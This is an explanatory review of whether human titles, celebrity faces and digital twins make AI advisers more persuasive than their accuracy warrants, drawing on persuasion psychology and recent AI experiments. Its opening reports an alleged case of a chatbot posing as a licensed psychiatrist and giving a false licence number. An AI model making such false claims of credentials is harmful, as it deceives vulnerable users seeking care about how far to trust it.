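# Whether borrowed human credibility lets AI persuade beyond its reliability

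## What borrowed credibility is and when trust outruns reliability

A Pennsylvania state investigator told "Emilie", a Character.AI chatbot character described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that the chatbot later claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave him an invalid licence number.

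Borrowed credibility is the trust an AI system gains from a source cue that belongs to a person, profession or institution and carries no information about the system's own accuracy. A source cue is anything that shows an audience who is speaking, such as a name, face, voice, title, uniform or logo. Patients have good reason to defer to the title "doctor" when a doctor holds it, because medical schools and licensing boards have checked what the doctor knows. Nobody has run those checks on a chatbot that displays the title. Researchers disagree about how much these cues matter. The cues may lead people to believe AI systems more than the systems' accuracy warrants, or people may be ready to believe the same answers without them.

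### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists have studied how speakers influence an audience, apart from what they say, since Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale ran experiments on opinion change in the mid-twentieth century. The Yale group divided source credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker is likely to be honest). The audience judges both and can be wrong about either. *The continued influence effect and situation models* similarly defines source credibility as a source's perceived willingness and capability to give reliable information. It adds that the judgment applies to a specific context, so a cardiologist's credibility on heart drugs is no reason to trust her advice on mortgages.

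Someone can have expertise without being trustworthy, or the reverse. A used-car dealer knows the car but may lie about it, whereas an honest friend may know nothing about cars. A medical title mostly makes an AI system seem expert, while a relative's voice mostly makes it seem trustworthy. The questionnaire in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) separates doubts about an adviser in the same way. Participants estimated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, then rated how likely it was that the adviser had simply been mistaken and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer.

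A source's credibility has a moderate effect on how much it persuades. *Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 54 data sets in which people received a message from either a credible or a non-credible source. According to the summary in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, the credible source was more persuasive by 0.35 or 0.42 of a standard deviation immediately after the message, depending on the statistical model. The average person who heard the credible source was therefore more persuaded than roughly 65% of those who heard the non-credible one. This gap probably overstates what a title would add to a chatbot, because the comparison was with a source people had reason to doubt, and they may not have the same doubts about an AI system without a title.

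### The kinds of cue

An endorser is a known person who lends recognition and reputation to a product, cause or service. A celebrity endorser brings an AI system recognition and liking by appearing beside it or seeming to speak for it. Titles, white coats, uniforms and hospital logos signal expertise. A face or voice the listener already knows adds familiarity, as does a speaker who seems to be a peer, such as a fellow patient or someone from the same town. One product can combine all of these. A digital twin, an avatar that has a specific real person's likeness and is controlled by an AI or a human, could present a patient with the face and voice of her own doctor.

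Any of these cues can be false, as with Emilie's alleged licence, a cloned voice that asks a grandmother for money, or an account that poses as a neighbour. Some cases are hard to classify. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Character.AI's chatbots present themselves as fictional characters, so a single conversation can contain both an open fiction and a literal claim to a licence.

Other cues are used with the owner's permission. An actor sells the use of his voice, a physician agrees to a digital twin, or an organisation puts its name on an AI adviser. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) examines the last of these. Permission resolves the owner's objection, but users may still trust the assistant too much, because a contract with an actor doesn't affect how often the assistant is right. An organisation's logo does give users real information about accuracy if the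 organisation has tested the system and answers for its mistakes, and to that extent the credibility is no longer borrowed.

An AI can also gain credibility from style without impersonating anyone, through clinical vocabulary, a steady voice or citations. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, found that a falling pitch makes a speaker sound confident and, under some conditions, more persuasive. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research in which citations raised trust even when the support behind them was weak, whereas *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which they were associated with less acceptance of wrong answers. Both findings may hold if citations help readers who open them but only reassure those who don't. Style is a marginal case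 of borrowed credibility, but experimenters have to hold it constant. If a chatbot becomes more fluent and clinical when it plays a doctor, its extra persuasiveness may come from the prose, and a careless study would attribute it to the doctor's title.

### When people lean on the speaker

How much a cue matters depends on how carefully the listener thinks about the message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives the best-known account of this. "Elaboration" means careful thought about the information relevant to the issue, and it ranges from none to a great deal. People who have both the motive and the ability to weigh arguments tend to follow the central route, judging the case on its merits. People who lack either tend to follow the peripheral route, where a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive source, can change their minds without much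 thought. Cues matter less as scrutiny increases, though the model does not imply that they stop mattering. It also predicts that opinions formed by weighing arguments last longer and guide behaviour better than those formed through cues.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on 145 students, who heard a tape arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. The experimenters told half of them that the rule might start the following year, and the other half that it would start in ten years, too late to affect them. They also varied the source label, a statement (true or false) of who produced a message. Some students believed that the tape drew on a report by a local high-school class, others on one by a national commission led by a Princeton professor. The arguments were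 either strong, with statistics and data, or weak, with quotations and personal anecdotes. Strong arguments persuaded students who might have to take the exam more than weak ones did, and the source made no significant difference to them. Students with nothing at stake agreed more when the source was the commission, and strong arguments did not persuade them significantly more than weak ones.

The expert label looks less powerful when compared with a further group of 18 students who heard no tape. Only strong arguments, given to students with something at stake, produced significantly more support than in that group. The commission's name did not, although with fewer than 20 students in each group the study could easily have missed a real effect. On an 11-point scale of how qualified the speaker seemed, the prestigious label raised the average from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised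 it from 4.9 to 7.6. Listeners inferred expertise from the quality of the case more than from the credential. A chatbot that argues well can presumably earn a reputation for expertise in the same way, without a credential. Survey ratings of how expert it seemed will not, on their own, show whether that impression came from its arguments or from a credential.

The model predicts that the cue will matter a lot in a short advert, because the viewer has little at stake and hardly any argument to weigh. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) showed 160 students a magazine advert for an invented razor, endorsed by either two sports stars or ordinary citizens of Bakersfield, California. Some students expected to pick a free toothpaste afterwards, so they had no reason to care about razors. They rated the razor about 1.1 points higher,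 on a scale from −4 to +4, when the stars endorsed it. Students who expected to pick a razor rated it no higher with the stars than without. The endorsers did not change how likely even the indifferent students said they were to buy the razor.

As a long chat goes on, the arguments should matter more and the name on the screen less, because the user usually chose the topic, cares about the answer and can ask for reasons. But this holds only if the user can judge those reasons. Petty and Cacioppo note that a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to scrutinise a message may have to fall back on source credibility. A patient who asks whether two drugs interact fits that description. The model therefore predicts that a borrowed title will have a weak effect in a long chat about, say, a local tax that the user understands, and possibly a strong one in an equally long chat about a diagnosis.

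Length alone can also mislead. In the model, the number of arguments is a possible peripheral cue, so a chatbot that lists nine reasons may persuade someone who hasn't weighed any of them. A title at the top of the chat can affect how people read everything below it. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes how source cues can bias how people process arguments even when they are willing and able to think hard.

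The evidence for the model is mixed. In the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, the influence of credibility depended on ability and motivation only when people had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message itself, and there the effect faded quickly. This narrows the model's scope, but AI advice remains a concern because people often ask chatbots about things on which they have no opinion yet, and they may act on the answer the same evening. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a replication at nine sites with 1,219 participants, which confirmed that argument quality matters differently to people who enjoy thinking and people who don't, though the effect was much smaller than in the original study. This supports the model's claim about arguments, but the study did not test its claim about sources.

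*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* raises a different challenge. Participants judged how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim, and both argument quality and source reliability affected their judgments, however carefully the character was thinking. Because participants judged someone else's belief rather than being persuaded themselves, the experiment is weak evidence about a distracted viewer. Still, the Bayesian idea behind it is a useful corrective, because a source's reliability is evidence that a careful thinker should use. Deferring to a doctor's title therefore isn't laziness, and a false title can fool attentive people too.

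### Measuring belief beyond reliability

Researchers can measure whether a cue increases trust without knowing if a system's answers are correct, but they need to know this to judge whether people trust the system too much. Reliability here means the share of a system's answers in a given domain that are correct. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* draws on human factors research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A person can rate a chatbot as trustworthy and then ignore its advice, or follow its advice while complaining about it.

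*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Discernment combines both in one number, the acceptance rate for correct advice minus the acceptance rate for incorrect advice. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and so does someone who accepts 70% of answers at random, even if the adviser is right 70% of the time. By this measure, a cue makes an AI system persuade beyond its reliability when, for the same set of answers, it raises acceptance of the wrong ones by more percentage points than acceptance of the right ones.

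Take an invented adviser that is right 70% of the time, first without a doctor's title and then with one.

| | Without the title | With the title |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 40% | 65% |
| All answers accepted | 68% | 82.5% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 25 points |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | about 18% | about 24% |

Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Without the title, users accept 560 right answers and 120 wrong ones. With it, they accept 630 right answers and 195 wrong ones. The title therefore leads users to accept 145 more answers, 70 right and 75 wrong. Fewer than half of these extra answers are right, although the adviser is right 70% of the time.

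Now suppose that users distrusted the same adviser too much at first, accepting only 50% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and that a title raises these rates to 80% and 40%. Total acceptance rises from 44% to 68%, a bigger increase than in the table, but discernment doubles from 20 to 40 points and the wrong share of accepted answers falls from about 20% to about 18%. A study that recorded only total acceptance, or only ratings of trust, would make this title look like the more dangerous of the two, even though it left users better off.

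Discernment also doesn't account for how often the adviser is wrong. If an adviser that is right 95% of the time had the acceptance rates in the table, the title would add 95 acceptances of right answers and 12.5 acceptances of wrong ones per 1,000 answers. Discernment would still drop by 15 points, but most users would accept that trade unless taking a wrong answer was nearly eight times as harmful as missing a right one, as it sometimes is in medicine. If the two errors were equally harmful, the title would help users at these rates only when the adviser was right more than about 71% of the time. A useful study therefore has to report the adviser's reliability as well as both acceptance rates.

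Knowing what users thought beforehand also helps in measuring over-reliance. A user who already held the wrong answer will seem to accept it from the AI, even though no credibility cue persuaded them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance more strictly, including only cases where the user was right at first, the AI was wrong and the user switched. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also starts from the person's prior judgment, and compares the results with the best anyone could do by combining that judgment with the AI's recommendation.

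Some think people are more likely to believe an AI's answers, including wrong ones, when the same answers come with a trusted name, face or title. Others think the content of a message persuades far more than the credibility of its source, as Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued about persuasion in general in 1981. A third view is that people over-trust AI even without a human name attached, so a borrowed identity would add little.

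## The case that a famous or trusted identity lends AI unearned trust

The view that an AI's borrowed identity is what persuades people starts from two old observations. People believe the same words more readily when they come from a trusted name, and products can sell better when the right famous person endorses them. An AI system can now display a sign of credibility it has not earned while its users keep trusting that sign out of habit.

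### One article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested whether Yale history students would change their minds more when an article carried a trusted name. Five days before reading the articles, the students filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. It included questions on the articles' four topics and on how trustworthy they found a long list of writers and publications. An experimenter then came to class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, each with its supposed source at the end.

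An article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. Another, on whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, was attributed to either a medical journal or a mass-market picture magazine. The other two articles covered a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Hovland and Weiss prepared versions for and against each position, and attributed each version to the trusted source for some students and the less trusted source for others, so that the trusted names did not always get the more plausible side.

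The main analysis used the 61 students who answered questions before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later. When an article carried a trusted name, the share of cases in which students moved towards its conclusion was 23.0 percentage points larger than the share in which they moved away. With a distrusted name, the difference was 6.6 points. Yet students learned about as much either way, averaging 3.4 and 3.3 correct answers to four factual questions. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

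The name also changed how good the argument looked. Students thought the facts justified the conclusion in 58% of cases when they read it under a trusted name and 42% when they read it under a distrusted one, although the facts were identical. This makes it hard to separate the speaker's influence from that of the arguments, because someone who says the arguments were convincing may be partly reporting an effect of the name.

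The results varied a good deal by topic. The net shift on submarines was 36 points for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist whom only 21% of the students trusted produced a slightly larger shift (16.7 points) than *Fortune* magazine (12.9 points). That difference may be chance, since each figure comes from about 30 readers, but the columnist might also have seemed to know the film business.

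Hovland and Weiss thought that most of the overall gap came from students rejecting the distrusted sources, but they noted that they had no neutral baseline to show how much the trusted names added. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a distrusted source lowers belief than that a trusted one raises it. A human face may still make AI more persuasive to users who start out distrusting it, by removing the effect of that distrust.

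Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The net shift had fallen to about 12 points for the trusted sources and risen to about 14 for the distrusted ones, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers had stopped connecting the content with its source, and so no longer had that reason to reject it.

The influence of a celebrity's face on an AI service might not fade like this, because users see the face again whenever they open the service. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues included in their meta-analysis, the credible source's advantage was 0.35 of a standard deviation at first. Three weeks later, it was 0.75 among people the experimenters reminded of the source and 0.02 among the others. The groups had only about 40 to 50 people each, so the size of the rebound is uncertain.

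The meta-analysis also measures how much more a source's credibility sways people without a prior opinion. Among people with no prior opinion and little or moderate knowledge of the topic, the credible source's immediate advantage was 0.75 standard deviations, which fell to 0.35 by a later test, about two weeks afterwards on average. Among people with the same level of knowledge who already had an opinion, the immediate advantage was 0.33.

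Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviewed five decades of this research and found that high-credibility sources generally persuade more than low-credibility ones. It also found that high credibility can make a source less persuasive, depending on factors such as the message, audience and channel. A borrowed title is therefore unlikely to increase belief in an AI system's claims by a fixed amount.

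### How a celebrity's reputation reaches a product

In the 1880s the soap maker Pears paid the actress Lillie Langtry £132 to praise its soap in an advert. The textbook chapter *Celebrity Endorsement* describes such a contract as renting a reputation the celebrity has built up. Early theories explained endorsement by the endorser's own qualities, mainly expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness. Those qualities don't fully explain why Bill Cosby, then a well-liked star, did well for the dessert brand Jell-O and badly for the brokerage firm E.F. Hutton.

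McCracken (1989), in *Who Is the Celebrity Endorser?*, criticised the early theories and proposed "meaning transfer" instead. An endorser is effective, on this account, because of what he or she has come to stand for in a culture, and that meaning moves in stages:

1. The celebrity acquires meanings from roles, achievements and public behaviour. Canning and West, in *Celebrity endorsement in business markets*, give the example of Richard Branson, whom people may associate with a relaxed management style, a competitive spirit and fun.
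2. A company decides what it wants its product to mean, picks a celebrity whose image contains that meaning, and makes an advert that suggests a likeness between the two. The viewer has to complete the step by noticing the likeness.
3. The consumer takes the meaning from the product into his or her own life, for instance by wearing a watch because of the sort of person it suggests.

None of these stages requires the meaning to be true of the product. Langtry's complexion was no evidence about the soap, and an actor's reputation for playing honest men is no evidence that a chatbot's answers are honest. A digital twin also shortens the second stage, because the user sees one figure that is both star and product, while someone viewing an advert has to connect the two.

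But meaning transfer mostly explains why people want a product, and they can want it without believing its maker's claims. Someone may buy the watch for its glamour while knowing that a cheaper one keeps better time. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect people to use a celebrity assistant than to expect them to accept its wrong answers.

The match-up hypothesis holds that endorsement works best when the endorser fits the product. Kamins tested it in 1990 with two actors, Tom Selleck as the attractive celebrity and Telly Savalas as the unattractive one. Selleck seemed a more credible spokesperson and made the advert more appealing, but only when the product was connected with attractiveness. Two studies in *Matching products with endorsers* (Till and Busler, 1998) suggested that an endorser's expertise matters more to the fit than good looks do.

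If the hypothesis carries over to AI, a film star's face should add little to people's trust in a tax assistant, and less than a former tax inspector's face would. That would limit the harm from celebrity likenesses. It would also give companies a reason to put doctors' faces on health assistants and lawyers' faces on legal ones, and users of those services often cannot check the answers themselves.

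### When any system can display the title

A film star's face was never good evidence of a razor's quality, but a medical title is good evidence that a person knows medicine, because medical schools fail weak students, licensing boards can strike off bad doctors, and impostors risk prosecution. "Emilie", the chatbot in the Pennsylvania case, got its title from a line in a character description. When AI uses a title without the checks that made it informative, even a listener who reasons well can trust it too much.

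Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence should change a probability, shows the size of the mistake. Suppose that 60 of every 100 advisers are reliable, meaning that their answers are right often enough to act on, and that 80% of the reliable advisers have a title, compared with 20% of the others. Then 48 reliable advisers and 8 unreliable ones have a title, so the chance that a titled adviser is reliable is 48 out of 56, or about 86%.

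The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that an adviser is reliable start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The title multiplies them by four, giving odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. Only the ratio between the two groups' rates matters, so the answer would be the same if 40% of reliable advisers and 10% of unreliable ones held the title.

If any AI system can display the title, the title becomes equally common among reliable and unreliable advisers. Seeing it then provides no evidence of reliability, so the probability that an adviser is reliable stays at 60%. A listener who still puts it at 86% overestimates it by 26 percentage points. Her reasoning is sound, but she relies on an outdated estimate of how informative the title is.

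In practice, only some advisers would copy the title. The table uses the same 100 advisers throughout and changes only which of them display the title.

| Who displays the title | Reliable advisers with it | Unreliable advisers with it | Chance that a titled adviser is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its original holders | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Original holders and half of the other unreliable advisers | 48 | 24 | 67% |
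| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Original holders and all of the other unreliable advisers | 48 | 40 | 55% |

In the last row, an adviser with the title is slightly less likely to be reliable than one picked at random. This could happen if careful companies refuse to let a chatbot claim a licence and careless ones allow it. The second row suggests that even a little copying can make the title much less informative. When only 16 of the 100 advisers copy it, the title loses almost three quarters of the 26 points it used to add.

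Some people will surely stop giving weight to a chatbot's claim to be a doctor once they know that a chatbot can say this. But the habit of trusting people who say they are doctors still serves patients well with human doctors, and patients often never find out whether a piece of advice was right. Crano and Riffat, who revisit the Yale research on credibility for the internet age, describe an often blind acceptance of absurd beliefs online, which does not suggest that audiences adjust quickly. Learning also has a downside, because people who come to doubt every title they see online will also doubt the real doctors there.

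A better objection is that the listener over-trusts by 26 points only if 60% was the right starting estimate. If 90% of AI advisers were reliable and she gave them only a 60% chance, the empty title would raise her estimate to 86%, which by luck is closer to the truth. The argument from detached cues establishes that the title gives her no good reason to raise her estimate. Whether she ends up trusting too much depends on how reliable the systems are and how reliable she thought they were before.

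A celebrity's likeness also carries less information about reliability than a real endorsement, though celebrity endorsements carried less to begin with. A star who endorses a product risks their reputation, can turn down a bad product, and has seen the lines in the advert. A digital twin generates its answers in conversations the star never hears. Even a star who approved the use of their face, and perhaps a general brief, has not vouched for any particular answer. If someone copied the face without permission, the star has not vouched for the twin at all.

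### Celebrity twins in customer service

*Celebrity at Your Service*, a paper presented at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in 2023, tested whether a famous likeness earns trust for a system that is no better than its rivals. The researchers used neural rendering to create a digital version of the actor Hugh Jackman as a customer service agent. The more users saw an agent as a celebrity, the more able, benevolent and honest they thought it was. Those judgments made the agent seem more trustworthy and increased users' intention to use the service.

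Jackman's fame might reasonably make a figure seem kind or pleasant, but the finding about ability is surprising. He has no known expertise in customer service, so the match-up hypothesis would predict little benefit there. His likeness seems to have produced a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect spreads to others. However, the result depends on how much of a celebrity users perceived the agent to be, and people who are fond of Jackman may rate him higher on both fame and competence without one causing the other.

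*Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on digital twins controlled by either an AI or a human. Whether an AI or a human was in control, users judged the twin more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it resembled a celebrity, and they engaged with it more. The likeness didn't improve the AI or the human behind it, so the extra trust had no basis in the agent's performance. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a similar result for agents that looked and sounded like someone the participants knew.

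Participants may have had a sensible reason for part of this. Outside a laboratory, a company that can afford a film star can probably afford decent software, and it would waste an expensive campaign if the service were poor. A user might therefore treat the face as evidence of the company's budget. That inference fails in an experiment, where the same system is behind every face, and when a company or a scammer can copy the face for almost nothing. The detached-cue argument therefore applies even if the participants were being reasonable.

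Users placed the same trust in human operators, so the celebrity effect is not specific to AI. *Celebrity at Your Service* did find that users thought AI-controlled agents less benevolent than human-controlled ones, yet were more willing to use the service when an AI was in control. Evidently, something besides a human identity also draws people to automated advisers.

Qi, Wang and Tang (2026), in *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, compared product recommendations from celebrity twins, expert twins and realistic digital humans without a known identity. They separately measured cognitive trust, which rests on a judgment that the adviser is competent, and emotional trust, which rests on how people feel about the adviser. Celebrity twins made recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, while expert twins did so through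 both kinds.

These advantages depended on how intelligent the agent was. When its intelligence was high, expert twins earned the most cognitive trust, and both kinds of twin earned more emotional trust than the anonymous figures. When its intelligence was low, the anonymous figures earned the most emotional trust, and identity made no significant difference to cognitive trust. A famous identity may raise expectations that an agent with low intelligence then fails to meet.

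This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a trusted enough name can make people trust any AI. It is less reassuring about recent systems, which seldom seem unintelligent. A language model can give a quick, fluent answer that is wrong, and if users judge it by how intelligent it seems, the conditions that favour expert and celebrity twins are becoming normal. Some of the added trust will be deserved as long as accuracy rises with apparent intelligence. The danger is greatest where apparent intelligence exceeds accuracy, as when a system writes confidently about a rare disease on which it has little reliable information.

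### What users do with a mistake

Both sets of Jackman-style experiments also tested reactions to errors, and these findings may matter more than the higher ratings. A user who trusts an adviser too much at first can still correct that mistake by noticing wrong answers. *Celebrity at Your Service* reports that customers forgave celebrity agents for a mistake more than other agents, and that the damage was the same whether a human or an AI was in control. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that a celebrity's likeness softened negative reactions to errors, and they suggest that it can protect a service against algorithm aversion, people's tendency to give up on an algorithm after seeing it fail.

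The Bayesian example shows what this forgiveness could consist of. Suppose that reliable advisers answer wrongly 10% of the time and unreliable ones 40% of the time. A wrong answer is then four times as likely to come from an unreliable adviser, so a listener who sees one should divide her odds that the adviser is reliable by four. A listener who started at 60% should drop to about 27%, while one who started at 86% because of an empty title drops to 60%. In this example the title offsets exactly one wrong answer, so the second listener trusts the adviser after its mistake as much as she should have trusted it at the start.

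She gave the error its full weight, but her trust fell by 26 points while the other listener's fell by 33, so a researcher who compared the two drops might conclude that she was more forgiving. She would have been forgiving if she had put the mistake down to bad luck because she liked the face, and only halved the odds, which would have left her at 75%. Trust ratings are not probabilities, but they also have an upper limit, so a smaller fall from a higher starting point could likewise occur with or without forgiveness.

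If a famous face only raises a user's initial trust, enough wrong answers will correct it, though later than they should. If the face also makes each error count for less, correction takes even longer, and may never happen for a user who hears wrong answers only occasionally. But tolerance can also help, because some people drop a good adviser after one slip, and a likeable face could prevent that mistake.

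### From trust to belief

The experiments on celebrity twins measured how customers judged an agent and whether they would use it or buy what it recommended. The main weakness of the case is that none of the reported results concerns whether people came to believe a false claim. A person may enjoy asking Jackman's double about a delivery and still check the date on the receipt. People could also become more willing to use a service while staying just as good at judging what it tells them, or even getting better. Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, a summary by one of the research groups, nevertheless lists the manipulation of users among its ethical concerns.

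A later experiment came closer to measuring persuasion. The University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service* recounts a seminar in which Alan Dennis, who co-wrote *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, described his team's test of a public health message about skin cancer. The team compared a digital Jackman with a digital human who was not a celebrity. Both the celebrity's likeness and the chance to interact made people trust and enjoy the message more. Those who trusted it more were more inclined to follow the advice, for example by having their skin checked, and both trust and enjoyment made people more likely to share it.

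Jackman has spoken publicly about his own treatment for skin cancer, so he fits this message far better than he fits customer service, and a star without that history might have had less effect. The experiment also measured intentions, which people do not always carry out. Still, it links a borrowed face to what people plan to do about their health, which matters more than their choice of shop. The advice to get checked was sound, so the people the face persuaded were better off. The result does not show whether they would have followed bad advice from the same face as readily.

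## The case that the arguments persuade, whoever seems to speak

Several researchers think that when an AI changes someone's mind, it is mainly because of the reasons it gives, not who seems to be speaking. A language model can answer almost any objection within seconds with a relevant fact, which few people can do outside their own field. On this view, a doctor's title or an actor's face adds little to a health message, because users who find the facts convincing would have found them convincing from anyone.

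Researchers can test the view by changing only who seems to have written an AI's words, which should make little difference to how much they persuade. They can also keep the speaker and remove the facts, which should eliminate most of the effect.

### One message under three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, varied what they told 1,601 Americans about who wrote a policy message. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words on each of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay athletes a salary, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told one group that an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" had generated the message, and another that a "policy expert" with the same training had written it. They told a third group nothing about the author. Each participant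 read one message and rated their agreement with the policy position from 0 to 100 before and after reading it.

Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average. An earlier version of the paper by Gallegos and colleagues reports average rises of 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. The differences between labels were all small after adjusting for the policy and people's starting views.

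| Comparison | Difference in attitude shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label minus human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label minus no label | 0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| Human label minus no label | 1.16 points | −0.69 to 3.00 |

The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. These intervals make it unlikely that the human label added more than about 3 points, or a third of the average shift. An advantage of 1 or 2 points is still possible, and could matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. When the researchers left out the 86 people who had not believed their label, the human label's lead over the AI label grew to 1.82 points (−0.10 to 3.74). Among older participants, the lead was 3.13 points.

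The experiment also compared two respectable sources. Hovland and Weiss found their large gap between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, and they might have found none between Oppenheimer and another physicist. The group with no label is a useful baseline, but most of its members still assumed a source, as 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

The researchers had also asked GPT-4o to cite two expert sources and quote an expert, so the message against geoengineering cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and quoted a climate scientist, Alan Robock. All three groups read those names. The experiment is good evidence that a label above such a message adds little, but it cannot show how persuasive the message would have been without any borrowed authority.

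### An expert who was a chatbot

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a belief each of them held. About half had named a conspiracy theory, and the rest had named another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", without saying that the expert was human. They also had the chatbot write in a more human style for some participants.

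After two rounds of conversation, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. A Bayesian comparison favoured, by about 500,000 to 1, a model that left out the label, the style and all their interactions. Because the comparison tested these terms together, the ratio overstates the evidence against a small effect of the label alone.

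Not everyone in the expert group believed they were talking to a person. In their final comments, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people quit the study when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5%) than when they knew it was an AI (42.7%). But the result also held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

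A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people also supports this view. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators had equal effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do. An average over so many settings could hide some where a human source increases persuasion and others where it reduces it.

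### Taking the facts away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, kept the AI as the speaker and changed what it did. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary of the theory, discussed the theory with GPT-4, and then rated their confidence in the summary again. The researchers ran eight versions of this experiment.

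| Version | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gave answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
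| Summary left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. The AI still told those participants that their theory was false, and it told more stories and appealed more to empathy. Its word and its bedside manner therefore moved people about a third as far as a conversation with facts. (An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect at all without evidence.)

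However, the instruction to avoid evidence also led the AI to cite fewer credible sources and experts. When another model scored the AI's opening messages, those in the no-evidence version were 1.90 standard deviations lower on factual rebuttal and 0.77 lower on citing such authorities. The drop in these citations may explain some of the lost persuasion.

The similar results in the other versions are also imprecise, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. Warning people about the AI's aim could easily have reduced persuasion by a smaller amount, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion, although labeling the chatbot as an AI did not.

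A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation itself was the cause. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A single message gives a chatbot hardly any chance to build rapport, so rapport probably explains little of the effect.

Trust in the speaker played some part. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversation reduced belief by an extra 2.1 points for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. People who trust AI more may also differ in other ways, so raising someone's trust by a point would not necessarily reduce their belief by an extra 2.1 points.

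### Sounding like a fellow partisan

People tend to listen to their own side, so a chatbot might persuade more by posing as a fellow Democrat or Republican. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 4,955 Americans in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against three positions, on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. In some messages it adopted a partisan's language and beliefs, and in others it argued without a role.

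Role-playing as someone on the reader's own side did not reliably make the messages more persuasive. The partisan version moved readers 1.23 points further than the plain version when the messages argued for a position and 1.28 points less when they argued against it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

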